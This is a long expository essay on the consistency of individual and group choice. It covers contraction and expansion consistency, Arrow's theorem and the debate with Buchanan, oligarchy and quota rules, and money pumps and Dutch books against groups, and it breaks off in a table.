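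Theorists call a choice function pseudo-rationalisable if it comes from a list of rankings in this way. Stewart connects the idea with the philosopher Isaac Levi, who was thinking of a person with an unresolved conflict between values. On Levi's view, such a person may regard several rankings as permissible, and an option is admissible if it is best on at least one of them. The agent's list has the same form, except that each ranking belongs to one of the principals.

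It is hard to say what this agent has done wrong. Rankings alone do not settle the question, so suppose that Dora and Evan also score the houses out of 10. Each gives 10 to their favourite, 0 to their least favourite and 4 to the lake. If the agent gives Dora's scores a weight of w and Evan's a weight of 1 − w, the sea scores 10w, the mountains score 10(1 − w), and the lake scores 4 whatever the weights. The lake beats the sea only if w is below 0.4, and it beats the mountains only if w is above 0.6. There is a reasonable case for the lake against either rival, but it relies on favouring Evan in the comparison with the sea and Dora in the comparison with the mountains. No single weighting makes the lake the best of the three, so the agent has a good reason not to choose it when all three are available.

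If each of them gives the lake 9 instead, it is best for every w between 0.1 and 0.9. An agent who still refuses the lake is ignoring a compromise that both principals like almost as much as their favorite. The agent could correct this by adding a compromise ranking to the list, which would make the lake choosable from all three. But the table of choices above is the same whether the lake scores 4 or 9, so we can't tell from a breach of expansion consistency whether the agent has served Dora and Evan badly.

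The agent's rule still limits such breaches. If Dora and Evan both rank the lake first on one menu, and one of them ranks it first on another, then that person also ranks it first on the two menus combined. So an option that is the only choosable one on one menu, and is choosable on another, must be choosable on the combined menu. Stewart calls this weak gamma. He proves that choices satisfy both contraction consistency and weak gamma exactly when they can be generated by a list of preference relations, which need only be acyclic. So the list could include principals like the coffee drinker, whose indifference is not transitive, although path independence might then fail.

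Dora and Evan's agent keeps contraction consistency and gives up expansion consistency. Researchers who study group decisions often do the reverse. Dong, for example, describes contraction consistency as the main source of many impossibility results about collective choice, and proposes dropping it and keeping expansion consistency. Few people would drop either condition for a person choosing only for themselves, unless they doubted that rationality requires these conditions at all.

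### The last apple

Sen had that doubt, and his best-known example is about manners. A guest at dinner sees one apple left in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If the basket had held a second apple, the guest would have taken the first. The guest would therefore choose this apple from a menu of three options (this apple, the other apple or nothing) but not from a menu without the other apple. This breaks contraction consistency, but the behaviour makes complete sense once we know that the guest wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

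The example supports Sen's claim that consistency depends on something outside the choices themselves. Taking an apple from one basket and leaving it in another is not contradictory in itself, as asserting a statement and its denial would be. It would be a mistake for someone who cared only about eating fruit, but it makes sense for a polite guest. Choices can also satisfy every condition on menus while defeating the chooser's aim, as when someone who wants comfort always takes the least comfortable chair. Those choices satisfy the conditions because they follow a single ranking of chairs, from least to most comfortable.

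One reply from defenders of contraction consistency is that a menu can give the chooser information. In an example that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, but changes to steak on hearing that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner prefers steak if it is cooked well, and the longer menu suggests a skilled chef. The two choices rest on different beliefs about the steak, so defenders can say that contraction consistency applies only while the chooser's information stays the same. This reply seems right, but it does not help with the apple, because the guest learns nothing about the apple from what else is on offer.

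Defenders of the condition can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, as Maurice said about his two ways of staying at home. The guest has then never rejected an option that they would have taken from a longer menu. This saves the condition, but only by relying on a judgement about which differences matter to a polite person. That is a judgement about the guest's values, which Sen said we would have to examine.

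A more modest defence makes the condition depend on the agent's aims. If an agent is trying to get whatever is best, and its standard for "best" doesn't change with the menu, breaking contraction consistency means it has failed at least once by its own standard. Many agents have such an aim. An investor who cares only about returns, for example, can't use the guest's excuse. On this defence, we have to find out whether an agent has a fixed standard before we can criticise its choices. For someone who acts on behalf of others, this means asking what they were appointed to do.

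### Choosing in a position of trust

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, extended the argument from the menu to the act of choosing. People may care about how a choice comes about, including who makes it, and they may have to choose before they have made up their minds. Both points matter for fiduciaries, people in positions of trust who must act for someone else's benefit.

Suppose a trustee needs a builder to repair a house that belongs to two orphans, and the best bid comes from the trustee's daughter. The trustee would be pleased if a court gave her the contract, but would not personally award it to her. The bids and the benefits to the orphans are the same in both cases, but the trustee has a duty not to favour family, which applies only to the trustee's own choices. An observer who recorded only bids and winners would think the trustee's choice contradicted the trustee's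 preference.

Suppose the trustee must invest by Friday for a widow who needs a steady income and children who would gain more from growth. The trustee cannot say whether a bond or a fund of shares would be better overall, and does not think them equally good. Stewart describes Sen's view that people can still choose reasonably despite such gaps. The trustee can take a maximal option, which is one to which they prefer no other. Both investments are maximal here. If the bank adds a second bond that pays slightly more interest than the first, the trustee will drop the first bond but may still take the shares. This breaks Sen's condition beta, under which, if two options are both choosable, adding more options must leave both choosable or neither. The trustee's choices still satisfy contraction and expansion consistency. Applying beta here means treating the bond and the shares as tied, when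 the trustee has simply not finished comparing them.

If Dora and Evan's agent worked this way, it would reject a house only when both of them preferred another one. They disagree about every pair of houses, so the agent could take the lake house from all three, and the breach of expansion consistency would disappear. The breach came from Levi's stricter requirement that an option be best on some permissible ranking, not from their disagreement alone.

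The choices of a planner who adds up people's interests can depend on the menu in a different way. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2023) describe two rules that score each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1, then choose the option with the highest total. One rule takes the worst and best outcomes from the menu, while the other takes them from everything that might have been possible, whether or not it is on the menu.

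Peitler and Schlag discuss a case about five kindergarten children that shows how much the rules can differ. Under plan X, four of the children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only X and Y are on the menu, the first rule gives X four points and Y one, so the planner lets the child die to give the others one more toy each. Now add four more plans. In each, a different one of the first four children dies and the others get 1,001 toys each. Death is now the worst outcome for every child, and having one toy fewer lowers a child's score only slightly, say by a hundredth of a point. If being cured gives the fifth child 0.99 points, Y scores 4.95 and every other plan scores 4. The planner now chooses Y but would reject it again without the four extra plans, which violates contraction consistency.

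Under the second rule, the planner chooses Y from both menus, because the rule considers how bad death would be for each child even when no available plan would kill that child. The inconsistency here came from ignoring relevant information. Peitler and Schlag don't think all dependence on the menu arises this way, since ideas of fairness may also depend on what is feasible. They would let the planner's ranking change when an option is removed, unless each person affected considers that option equal in value to some option or lottery still on the menu.

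An agent for several parties might adopt a lower standard and promise only to leave no one worse off than they are now. Bossert and Suzumura study choices that are at least as good as a reference option, such as the status quo. This standard is very weak by itself, because if the reference option at each stage is whatever the agent holds, the agent can exchange Y for X, X for Z and Z for Y, and each exchange will be an improvement. To rule this out, we must add a coherence requirement. Bossert and Suzumura prove that it makes no difference which of the usual ones we add. For a single chooser, any choices that meet this standard with acyclic preferences also meet it with a complete and transitive ranking.

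### Choices that defeat their own ends

In *Rational choice*, Ahmed tests choices by asking what could persuade a chooser, by their own standards, that something is wrong. He counts choices as rational if no series of decisions could lead the chooser to an outcome that they would have rejected in a single choice from all the outcomes of the series. In symbols, C\*(T) ⊆ C(T\*) for every decision tree T, where T\* is the set of all outcomes in the tree, C\*(T) is the set of outcomes that the agent's choices may lead to, and C(T\*) is the set of outcomes that the agent would not reject in a single choice from T\*.

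A party guest fails this test if they take the larger of any two quantities of wine but, out of all the possible quantities, want exactly one glass. Suppose the host offers one glass and, if the guest accepts, a second. The guest ends up with either no wine or two glasses. A guest who foresees this will be glad if the host promises to serve them exactly one. Ahmed thinks the guest's willingness to be bound shows why the standard should matter to people who fail it.

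The same standard can be stated for menus. If we divide a menu into shorter menus, which may overlap, at least one of the shorter menus must lead only to options that the agent could choose from the whole menu. Ahmed proves that this standard requires expansion consistency but neither contraction consistency nor beta.

Mr S can therefore keep his cyclic preferences and still refuse A-minus when the head of department offers it at the start of the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose that, given a free choice from A, B, C and A-minus, he would accept any job except A-minus. He can then refuse A-minus because he will go on to get B or C, either of which he accepts. Under backward induction, he compared A-minus with B as if nothing else were available. Ahmed, discussing Rabinowicz's repeated offers, argues that people should instead ask which outcomes are worth choosing out of all those they can still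 reach. Mr S breaks contraction consistency, because he accepts B from the full menu but not when the only alternative is A. But he has already rejected that condition by having cyclic preferences, so Ahmed thinks that using it against him would beg the question.

Ahmed's standard also suits the self-torturer, a hypothetical person who can accept a tiny, irreversible increase in pain each week for $10,000. The self-torturer prefers each step to the one before it, but would never choose the last of 100 steps, which means constant agony, if offered all 100 at once. These preferences sound natural, but they break contraction consistency. Ahmed asks only that the self-torturer stop somewhere along the way, without having to change them.

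The standard is also lenient in cases where leniency is less appealing. Suppose Mr S would accept A-minus from the full menu, although he would never take it if the only alternative were A. He then pays $25 for the job he already had, is satisfied, and passes the test. Ahmed accepts this consequence because he holds that an option may be worth choosing from a long menu even if the agent would reject it in a choice between it and one other option on that menu. Mr S can perhaps defend spending his own $25 this way, but an agent spending Dora and Evan's money cannot, because they would rather have kept it, however satisfied the agent is.

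In another of Ahmed's examples, a committee has three equally suitable candidates for a job. It would accept any of them in a single vote, but the personnel department makes it choose in two stages, and it always begins by eliminating the candidate whose name comes last in the alphabet. The economist Peter Hammond held that the outcomes an agent may reach should depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how the decisions are arranged. The committee violates this requirement, because the alphabetically last candidate could get the job in a single vote but never in two stages. Ahmed replies that the committee wanted a suitable person and will always get one. The procedure may be unfair to the last candidate, but it does not follow that the committee has failed in its own aim.

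Dora and Evan's agent satisfies contraction consistency and path independence but fails Ahmed's test. Suppose one letting office has the sea and lake houses, another has the lake and mountain houses, and the agent has time to visit only one. Whichever office it visits, the agent may choose the lake house, which it would have rejected if all three houses had been on one list. By Ahmed's standard, the agent has then defeated its own ends. Dora and Evan may disagree. If they both rated the lake house 9 out of 10, the agent has found them a house they both like very much, and they would object instead to the rule that made it reject that house from the full list.

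## Must a group's decisions form a ranking, as a person's preferences should?

Dora and Evan's agent kept their two rankings separate. Arrow's impossibility theorem is about groups that try to merge their members' rankings into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* points out that the assumptions that rule this out look quite reasonable. It therefore matters which of them a group could give up.

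### Arrow's theorem

The theorem applies when there are at least three options and at least two people, though not infinitely many. It concerns rules that turn the members' rankings into a group preference, and it sets five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The Pareto condition: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
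- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between X and Y depends only on how the members rank X against Y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Collective rationality: the group's preference is complete and transitive.

No rule meets all five conditions. The first four concern whose views count and how. Only collective rationality concerns the structure of the result. It requires the group's decisions to form a ranking, as decision theorists require of one person's preferences.

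Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, gives a short proof that uses the rankings of Ann (A, B, C), Bea (B, C, A) and Cal (C, A, B). A set of people "carries" X over Y if the group prefers X to Y whenever everyone in the set does and everyone else prefers Y to X. By the Pareto condition, the whole group carries every pair. Suppose the smallest set that carries at least one pair consists of Ann and Cal, who carry A over B.

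1. Ann and Cal prefer A to B, and Bea prefers B to A, so the group prefers A to B.
2. Only Cal prefers C to B. If the group did too, then by independence Cal alone would carry C over B, and Ann and Cal would not be the smallest set. So the group finds B at least as good as C.
3. By transitivity, the group prefers A to C.
4. Only Ann prefers A to C, so Ann alone carries A over C. This contradicts the supposition that the smallest set has two members.

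In any larger set, one member can take Ann's place and the rest Cal's, while everyone outside the set takes Bea's. The same steps then rule out that set as the smallest, so the smallest set has one member.

That member is a dictator. Suppose it is Ann, whose preference for A over B decides the group's. Suppose also that she ranks A above B and B above C, while everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The group prefers A to B because Ann does, and B to C because everyone does, so by transitivity it prefers A to C. This holds however the others rank A and C, and by independence the group's ranking of A and C doesn't depend on where anyone ranks B. The group therefore prefers A to C whenever Ann does. Repeating the argument extends this result to every other pair.

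The proof uses collective rationality in a few places. Step 2 uses completeness to get from "the group does not prefer C to B" to "B is at least as good as C". Step 3 and the argument that Ann is a dictator use transitivity.

Independence is easy to confuse with contraction consistency, and Kretz and Puppe think Arrow did so, because he illustrated independence by deleting a candidate from a ballot. If their committee of seven counts Borda points afresh for each menu, each choice depends only on how the members rank the options on that menu, so independence in Arrow's sense holds. But contraction consistency fails, because A replaced B as the winner when C withdrew.

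Alternatively, the committee can score all three options together once and use those scores for every choice. Its choices then follow a ranking, with B first, C second and A third. But suppose the three members who rank B first, C second and A third move A up to second place. A now has 9 points to B's 8. This violates independence, because the committee switches from B to A although no member has changed how they rank those two.

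### Buchanan's objection

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), James Buchanan objected to the idea of collective rationality. He argued that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as an organism that exists apart from its members.

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the point in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When people act privately, they choose for themselves. A group decision results from combining the members' separate choices under an agreed rule. They saw no reason to expect such results to show any order, or to think order desirable even if a change of rules could produce it.

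They still assumed that each individual's preferences are transitive, because they thought the order we observe in economic and political life would be inexplicable without some such assumption. They also allowed that an observer could name some goals for a group and call its actions rational if they served those goals. This approach is useful when the members share the goals and accept some way of settling conflicts between them. It would suit a fire brigade better than a parliament, and it does not suit Ann, Bea and Cal, who have no goal in common.

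Denis thinks the objection does not apply to Arrow, who meant only that the group's decisions form an ordering, which one can check without supposing that the group has a mind. That is true, but one can check the results of a football league in the same way. If United beat City, City beat Rovers and Rovers beat United, the results form a cycle, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. Buchanan asked why anyone should hold a vote to a higher standard.

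According to Denis, Buchanan also argued that cycles could do some good because they keep decisions provisional, whereas a definite and irreversible decision would amount to a dictatorship of the majority. While majorities shift, debate continues and the members may move towards consensus.

Denis replies that Arrow's ranking covers only what the group can do today. Tomorrow the members may know more or want something else, and they can vote again whether or not today's ranking was transitive. This is a good answer if people change their minds. If they don't, an option that beats every other by a majority will win any later vote between pairs, and those who dislike it are stuck with it. Ann, Bea and Cal are never stuck in this way, because whoever has their worst option can always find a majority to replace it. If the group has settled on B, Cal can propose A and win with Ann's vote. If it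 has settled on A, Bea can propose C and win with Cal's vote. If it has settled on C, Ann can propose B and win with Bea's vote.

The protection that cycles give to people who keep losing is attractive when the group is deciding who will chair its monthly meeting, but much less so when it is building a bridge. Trading votes can also protect them. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a vote is usually one of a long series of decisions, so a member can trade support on one issue for support on a later one.

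### Arrow's reply

In the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963), Arrow replied that the critics had misunderstood him. By "collective rationality" he had meant only that the group's choices fit together as an ordering. He wanted them to do so because the final choice should not depend on the path by which the group reaches it.

An example in Boettke and Leeson's *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* shows what he was worried about. Three councillors must decide whether to put a park, a parking garage or a school on a vacant lot, and their rankings have the same pattern as Ann's, Bea's and Cal's. If they vote first between the park and the garage, the park wins but then loses to the school. With a different voting order, they would end up with the park. Whoever draws up the agenda can therefore choose what gets built, just as the head of department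 could choose Mr S's job.

Arrow thought this problem arose in practice. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he noted that deliberative bodies usually compare proposals in successive pairs. He saw the problem in a pure form in recent Congresses, which had to choose among no federal aid to state education, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

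His reply doesn't assume that a group has a mind, since the councillor who wanted the park can complain, as an individual, that it lost because of the order of the votes. But the reply supports a weaker condition than Arrow had required. The two friends who shared a dessert satisfied path independence without a single ranking, so a group that only wants to keep the agenda from affecting the outcome may not need full transitivity.

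Arrow and Buchanan also disagreed about markets. Arrow treated voting and the market as two ways of combining many people's tastes, and held that the market must fail collective rationality because it satisfies independence. Buchanan answered that people in a market never have to decide collectively, so only the individual buyers and sellers can be consistent or inconsistent. Boettke and Leeson similarly argue that a market, unlike a planned economy, does not need a shared scale of values, which the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no modern society has.

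Denis objects that the proof mentions neither voting nor markets, so it applies to both unless someone can show otherwise. He speculates that prices might make markets an exception. If two buyers offer £5 and £6 for one item, the market compares the amounts, and amounts of money cannot form a cycle. The buyer who offers less may be poorer and may gain more from the item, so the market is not comparing welfare. But some comparison between people is necessary, because Sen has shown that the impossibility remains when members report how strongly they prefer each option if the rule cannot compare those strengths between people.

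Sen returned to the exchange in 1995 and partly agreed with each side. He thought Buchanan's objection was strong against requiring a voting procedure to behave like a rational person, but weak when someone is judging what would be best for society. The official who must decide for Ann, Bea and Cal is making that kind of judgement.

However, Sen denied that a group could escape the difficulty by dropping collective rationality. In his Nobel lecture, he recalled proving an impossibility result just like Arrow's that makes no explicit demand for internal consistency. Suppose, for example, that any two members who prefer X to Y can block Y from every menu that contains X. When A, B and C are all available, Ann and Cal block B, Ann and Bea block C, and Bea and Cal block A. The group then has nothing it may choose, which we can see from this menu alone.

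A member's power to block Y whatever else is on the menu already links the group's choices from different menus, and Kretz and Puppe think it brings back the consistency requirement that Sen had meant to leave out. Their criticism seems fair, because someone who sees no reason why a group's choices should be consistent across menus has little reason to grant its members such a power.

### Asking for less than a ranking

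If the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its indifference need not be, as with the coffee drinker, the proof of Arrow's theorem fails at step 3. The group can prefer A to B, as Ann and Cal do, and be indifferent between C and each of the other two. Full transitivity would require it to prefer A to C, against Cal's wishes.

In 1969 the philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out what this freedom allows. Any rule that keeps unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and independence must give power to an oligarchy. When all the oligarchs prefer X to Y, so does the group. Each oligarch also has a veto, so if one of them prefers X to Y, the group cannot prefer Y to X. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If everyone is an oligarch, which sounds fairer, the group's preferences may not help it choose. Ann, Bea and Cal disagree about every pair, so their group would be indifferent between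 all three options.

Acyclicity is a weaker requirement still, and a group can sometimes meet it without giving anyone a veto. For example, a committee of four might compare three options by preferring X to Y exactly when at least three members do. If it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, at most one member would dissent from each preference, so at least one of the four would share all three, and that member's own preferences would form a cycle. No member has a veto under this rule, and the committee's preferences cannot form a cycle if its members' preferences are coherent.

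A fourth option spoils this. Let the members' rankings, from best to worst, be:

| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First | A, B, C, D |
| Second | B, C, D, A |
| Third | C, D, A, B |
| Fourth | D, A, B, C |

Three of the four prefer A to B, three prefer B to C, three prefer C to D, and three prefer D to A. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that when there are at least as many options as members, an acyclic rule must give someone a veto if it satisfies independence, treats all options alike, and never counts extra support against an option. The table shows why a veto is needed, because without one any three members could overrule the fourth on any pair, and the group's preferences would form a cycle.

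Large electorates with few options can avoid cycles more easily. With three options, no cycle can arise if an option needs more than two-thirds of the votes to beat another. With m options, it needs more than (m − 1)/m. The drawback is that many contests between two options would then have no winner.

A group can also keep the ranking by deciding fewer things. Boettke and Leeson note Arrow's view that majority decisions are rational when the members nearly agree, and they connect it with Hayek's advice to confine democratic decisions to matters on which people can agree. This approach gives up unrestricted domain, and it doesn't help councillors who disagree about a vacant lot but must decide what to do with it.

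### Choosing without a ranking

Often a group only needs to choose, not to rank the options it rejects. Kretz and Puppe therefore combine choice functions instead of rankings. A member's choice function specifies which options they would accept from each menu. Whether the group may choose an option from a menu depends only on which members would accept that option from that menu. Extra support can never count against an option, and if all members have the same choice function, the group adopts it. The group's choices must also meet the same consistency conditions as its members' choices.

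Majority voting on each question usually fails at once. If three members each accept a different one of three options, no option has a majority, and the group may choose nothing. The rules that do work depend on which conditions the members and the group must satisfy:

| Conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Contraction and expansion consistency | One member dictates every choice |
| Expansion consistency only, with at least four options | One member dictates the choice from every menu except the full one |
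| Path independence | An oligarchy: the group may choose whatever at least one oligarch accepts |
| Some option is choosable from every finite menu | Quota rules, if the group treats members alike and options on the same menu alike |

Expansion consistency is the main source of the near-dictator's power. Even when it is the only condition, the near-dictator can make any option choosable from the full menu, although they cannot always keep the others out. Roughly, the problem is that different people may support an option on two different menus. Evan would choose the lake house over the sea, and Dora would choose it over the mountains, but neither would choose it from all three. The only people sure to accept an option from the combined menu are those who accept it from both shorter ones. If expansion consistency requires the group to accept it too, their support must be enough, however few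 they are. Repeating the argument shrinks the set of people whose support is enough until one person remains.

Path independence allows a more equal arrangement in which every member is an oligarch. Dora and Evan's agent was already following such a rule. The rule gives Arrow much of what he wanted in his reply to Buchanan, as long as the group keeps every surviving option until the last stage. But the group rejects an option only when every member does, so a committee of twelve could finish deliberating with twelve acceptable options and still have to pick one.

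Quota rules can be more selective. Suppose seven members choose from three options, and each accepts at least one. Some option must then have at least three supporters, so a quota of three always leaves the group with something to choose, whereas a quota of four might not. To guarantee a choice, the quota has to fall as the number of options grows, and once there are as many options as members, a single supporter must be enough.

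Contraction consistency also requires that the quota in these rules not rise when options drop out. If a group of twelve requires three supporters when choosing from four options, it must still accept any option with three supporters when only two remain. Without contraction consistency, it could have required six.

These results depend on an independence condition stronger than Arrow's, as Kretz and Puppe acknowledge. Suppose again that Dora and Evan's agent rejects a house only when both clients prefer the same other house to it, so the agent may take the lake house. Now Evan comes to like the sea better than the lake, as Dora does, while still liking the mountains best. Both clients now prefer the sea to the lake, so the agent should drop the lake house. But Evan would not choose the lake from all three houses either before or after the change, so under the stronger condition the agent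 cannot drop it.

Kretz and Puppe conclude that such rules, and Gibbard's oligarchies more generally, are doubtful examples of independent group choice. One could as easily conclude that the condition leaves the agent without information it needs.

They also consider a weaker condition that lets the group consider everything the members accept from the menu it faces. This allows approval voting, in which the group may choose whichever options the most members accept. But approval voting violates contraction consistency. Suppose one member ranks A, B, C, another B, A, C, and a third C, B, A, and each accepts only their favourite from any menu. All three options tie. If C drops out, B beats A by two votes to one, so the group may no longer choose A.

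### Members who are not fully consistent

Arrow assumed that every member of a group has a ranking. Sandroni (2014), in *The Consistency of Social and Individual Choices*, considers members whose choices don't form a ranking and asks whether the group can be as consistent as its members. He uses a weakened version of the weak axiom of revealed preference, for people who always choose exactly one option. If someone takes X when only X and Y are available, and also takes X from a longer menu that includes Y, they must not take Y from any menu that contains both and is drawn from the longer one.

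Sandroni's example is a law-abiding citizen facing an attacker. She would rather use lethal force than suffer a permanent injury, and would rather be injured than hand over a large sum of money. If her only options are lethal force and injury, the law allows lethal force, and she uses it. If she can also pay, lethal force is no longer legal, so she accepts the injury. This violates contraction consistency, because she chooses the injury when all three options are available but not when paying is impossible. She still satisfies the weaker axiom, because adding more options would not make lethal force legal while she can still pay.

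Sandroni has the group delegate each decision to one member. Suppose the members are Ann and Bea. Bea decides if Ann picks something she would pass over on some shorter menu and Bea picks something Ann would not pass over on any shorter menu. Otherwise, Ann decides. For example, Ann takes A over B, A over C, and B over C, but picks B when all three are available. If Bea picks A from the three, the group takes A, and its choices follow the ranking A, B, C even though Ann's do not. Sandroni proves that under this rule the group satisfies the weaker axiom whenever its members do. The rule also satisfies independence and is not a dictatorship.

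Bea gets little from it. Ann decides every choice between two options, and if she is fully consistent, she decides everything. Kretz and Puppe describe similar rules, from a 2021 paper by Sandroni and Sandroni, as almost dictatorial. Sandroni himself proves a limit on sharing power more widely. With two members and at least four options, no delegation rule can satisfy independence, keep the group's choices within the weaker axiom, and also guarantee each member one decision of their own, whatever the other wants. His example of such a decision is which side of the bed to sleep on.

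Ann and Bea might reasonably refuse to give up that much for coherence. The theorems show how much power a group must concentrate, or how often it must leave matters undecided, for its choices to fit together in a given way. Buchanan could accept all of them as reasons to put up with cycles. Arrow's theorem doesn't establish that a group should want a ranking. He had to argue for that separately, from problems like the councillor's, who lost the park because of the order of the votes.

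## Can a group of coherent members be exploited, and would that make it irrational?

The councillor lost the park because of the order of the votes, and other councillors gained. But a cycle can also leave every member of a group worse off. The Upfront Money Pump, in which Mr S paid $25 for a job he already had, works on a group whose members vote by majority and pay from a shared fund.

### Three votes and a shared purse

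Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal jointly hold A, and A-minus is A with $25 less in the purse. Ann (A, B, C), Bea (B, C, A) and Cal (C, A, B) keep their earlier rankings, and each puts A-minus directly below A. A trader offers them A-minus, then B, then C, and stops as soon as a majority accepts. If they refuse all three offers, they keep A and pay nothing. They know the offers and each other's rankings in advance.

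| Vote | If they accept | If they refuse, they expect | Ann | Bea | Cal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A-minus | B | Accept | Refuse | Accept | A-minus |
| 2 | B | C | Accept | Accept | Refuse | B |
| 3 | C | A | Refuse | Accept | Accept | C |

Backward induction starts with the bottom row. Bea and Cal prefer C to A, so C would win the third vote. The second vote is therefore between B and C, and Ann and Bea vote for B. That makes the first vote a choice between A-minus and B, and Ann and Cal vote to hand over the $25. The group ends up with A-minus, although all three members prefer A and could have kept it by refusing every offer. A-minus is Pareto-dominated, meaning that another available outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none.

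Voters who never looked ahead would have paid nothing. They would have compared each offer with A, so all three would have refused A-minus, Ann and Cal would have refused B, and Bea and Cal would then have accepted C.

The loss can be far larger than $25. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers that takes more than a million dollars from Mr S, and the same series works on a group whose members need only have ordinary tastes. If Ann, Bea and Cal each care more about which option they get than about a cent, some majority will always pay a cent more to avoid the next offer. The group would therefore pay the million at the first vote, if its purse held that much.

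Compared with keeping A, each member loses a third of the $25. But refusing the first offer would have led to B, which Ann and Cal both like less than A-minus, so they gained by paying. Bea would have preferred B, her favourite, but she got the outcome she likes least and also paid her share of the $25.

It is hard to find a mistake in anyone's voting. At each vote, every member supports whichever of the two possible outcomes they prefer, and each loses one vote in three. If all three had planned to refuse every offer, no one could have upset the plan alone, since one vote cannot overturn two. But at the third vote, Bea and Cal would both have had to vote for A even though they preferred C, and neither has a reason to do that if there is any chance their own vote will decide the outcome.

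If Cal could make a binding promise to vote for A at the third vote, Ann and Cal would together refuse all three offers and save the money. But C is Cal's favourite, so if the promise can't be enforced, Ann should expect Cal to break it and should vote for B at the second vote.

Gustafsson's case against Mr S relied on Mr S having a plan that he could carry out alone, which was to walk away from every offer. No member of the group has such a plan, because the other two can outvote them. The majority's preferences stay the same throughout, as Mr S's did, but a different pair makes up the majority each time. All three can therefore complain about how they make decisions, without any of them having irrational preferences.

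### Rules that would stop the payment

The group accepts A-minus because refusing it leaves B and C to come. If the group's rules said that a vote to keep A closes the matter for a year, the first vote would be a choice between A and A-minus, and all three members would choose A. But Bea and Cal, who both prefer C to A, would have to wait a year for C. A rule against buying back what the group has given up would not help, because the group never gives up A in this series.

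The group might instead forbid a trade whenever every member would rather keep what they have. This rule blocks A-minus, but the group then holds the second vote and takes B. Nobody pays anything, but Ann and Cal prefer A-minus to B, so they might well vote to suspend the rule.

Requiring unanimous consent for every trade works better. Ann would veto C, she and Cal would veto B, and everyone would refuse A-minus, so the group would keep A for free. But the rule gives each member a veto, as in the largest of Gibbard's oligarchies, and Bea would be stuck with A as long as either of the others preferred it to the alternatives.

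The members could also choose once from all four outcomes before the trader arrives and bind themselves to the result. Any method that respects unanimous preferences would rule out A-minus, although a majority would still prefer something else to whatever they picked. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that exploitation schemes in general work only on agents who decide issues one by one. A competent agent who chooses a whole package of present and future decisions can avoid a sure loss even if its preferences are incoherent. He therefore reads exploitation arguments as advice to be coherent for agents who decide issues one by one.

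Rabinowicz was writing about single agents, who can find it inconvenient or impossible to make all their decisions together. The advice seems to suit groups too. Ann, Bea and Cal can protect their money by changing how they vote, which is easier than getting one of them to change their ranking.

### Who controls the agenda?

The trader's power came from setting the order of the votes. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, when there are enough possible policies, someone with that power can use majority cycles to reach any outcome they like. His result assumes that voters consider only the current vote. Voters who look ahead can resist some of these schemes, though in the Upfront pump they lose money because they look ahead.

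The voting procedure also affects how open a group is to manipulation. In the successive procedure, a group votes on the options in turn and stops at the first one that a majority accepts. In the amendment procedure, it votes between two options, and the winner faces the next one. Barberà and Gerber (2017) show in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that, when voters look ahead, the successive procedure is at least as open to manipulation as the amendment procedure for any given set of preferences, whatever majority the rules require.

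The trader's offers follow the successive procedure. Under the amendment procedure, with the options in the same order, A-minus would face B, the winner would face C, and the winner of that vote would face A. C would beat A in the last vote, but B and A-minus would each lose to A. The second vote is therefore effectively between C and A, so C wins and the group pays nothing. No other order would lead farsighted voters to A-minus either, because A beats A-minus and everything that A-minus beats. The trader could still get the group to A, B or C by choosing the right order, so the amendment procedure prevents the group from losing money but leaves the trader much of the power that comes from setting the agenda.

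A group can do badly even without a trader to exploit it. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* models perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences and decide yes-or-no issues one at a time. They can reach an outcome that every voter ranks near the bottom and that almost every other outcome Pareto-dominates. Changing the order of the issues does not always prevent this.

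For example, suppose Ann, Bea and Cal vote on three spending plans. Each plan gives $10 to two of them and costs the third $30, with a different person paying each time. Every plan passes two to one. Each member gains a total of $20 from two of the plans and loses $30 on the other, so everyone ends up $10 worse off. Looking ahead does not help, because no vote affects how the others will go. If they voted on the three plans as a package, they would reject it unanimously.

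### Two forecasts and one bank account

People who want exactly the same thing can also lose money together if they disagree about the facts. The standard way to show this is with a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss even though the person finds each bet acceptable. A person's credence in a claim is their degree of confidence in it. Someone with a credence of 40% would regard $40 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti called credences coherent if they do not expose a person to a Dutch book.

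Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, describe a man who is 40% confident that a Mars rover will launch and 60% confident that it will land on Mars. He will accept $45 for a bet that requires him to pay $100 if the rover launches, and he will pay $55 for a bet that gives him $100 if it lands. The two bets leave him $10 down from the start, and he can win $100 on the second only if he loses $100 on the first, because a rover cannot land without launching.

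A bookie could also make these two bets with two different people. One might be 40% confident of a launch and 30% confident of a landing, and the other 90% and 60%. Both are coherent, but if they share a bank account, the bookie can take the same $10 from them.

David Christensen made a similar point in 1991 with a story about shopping with his wife. He is 25% confident that it will rain, and she is 50% confident. A bookie bets him $1 against his $3 that it will rain, then finds his wife and bets her $2 against her $2 that it will not. Each thinks their own bet is fair.

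| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
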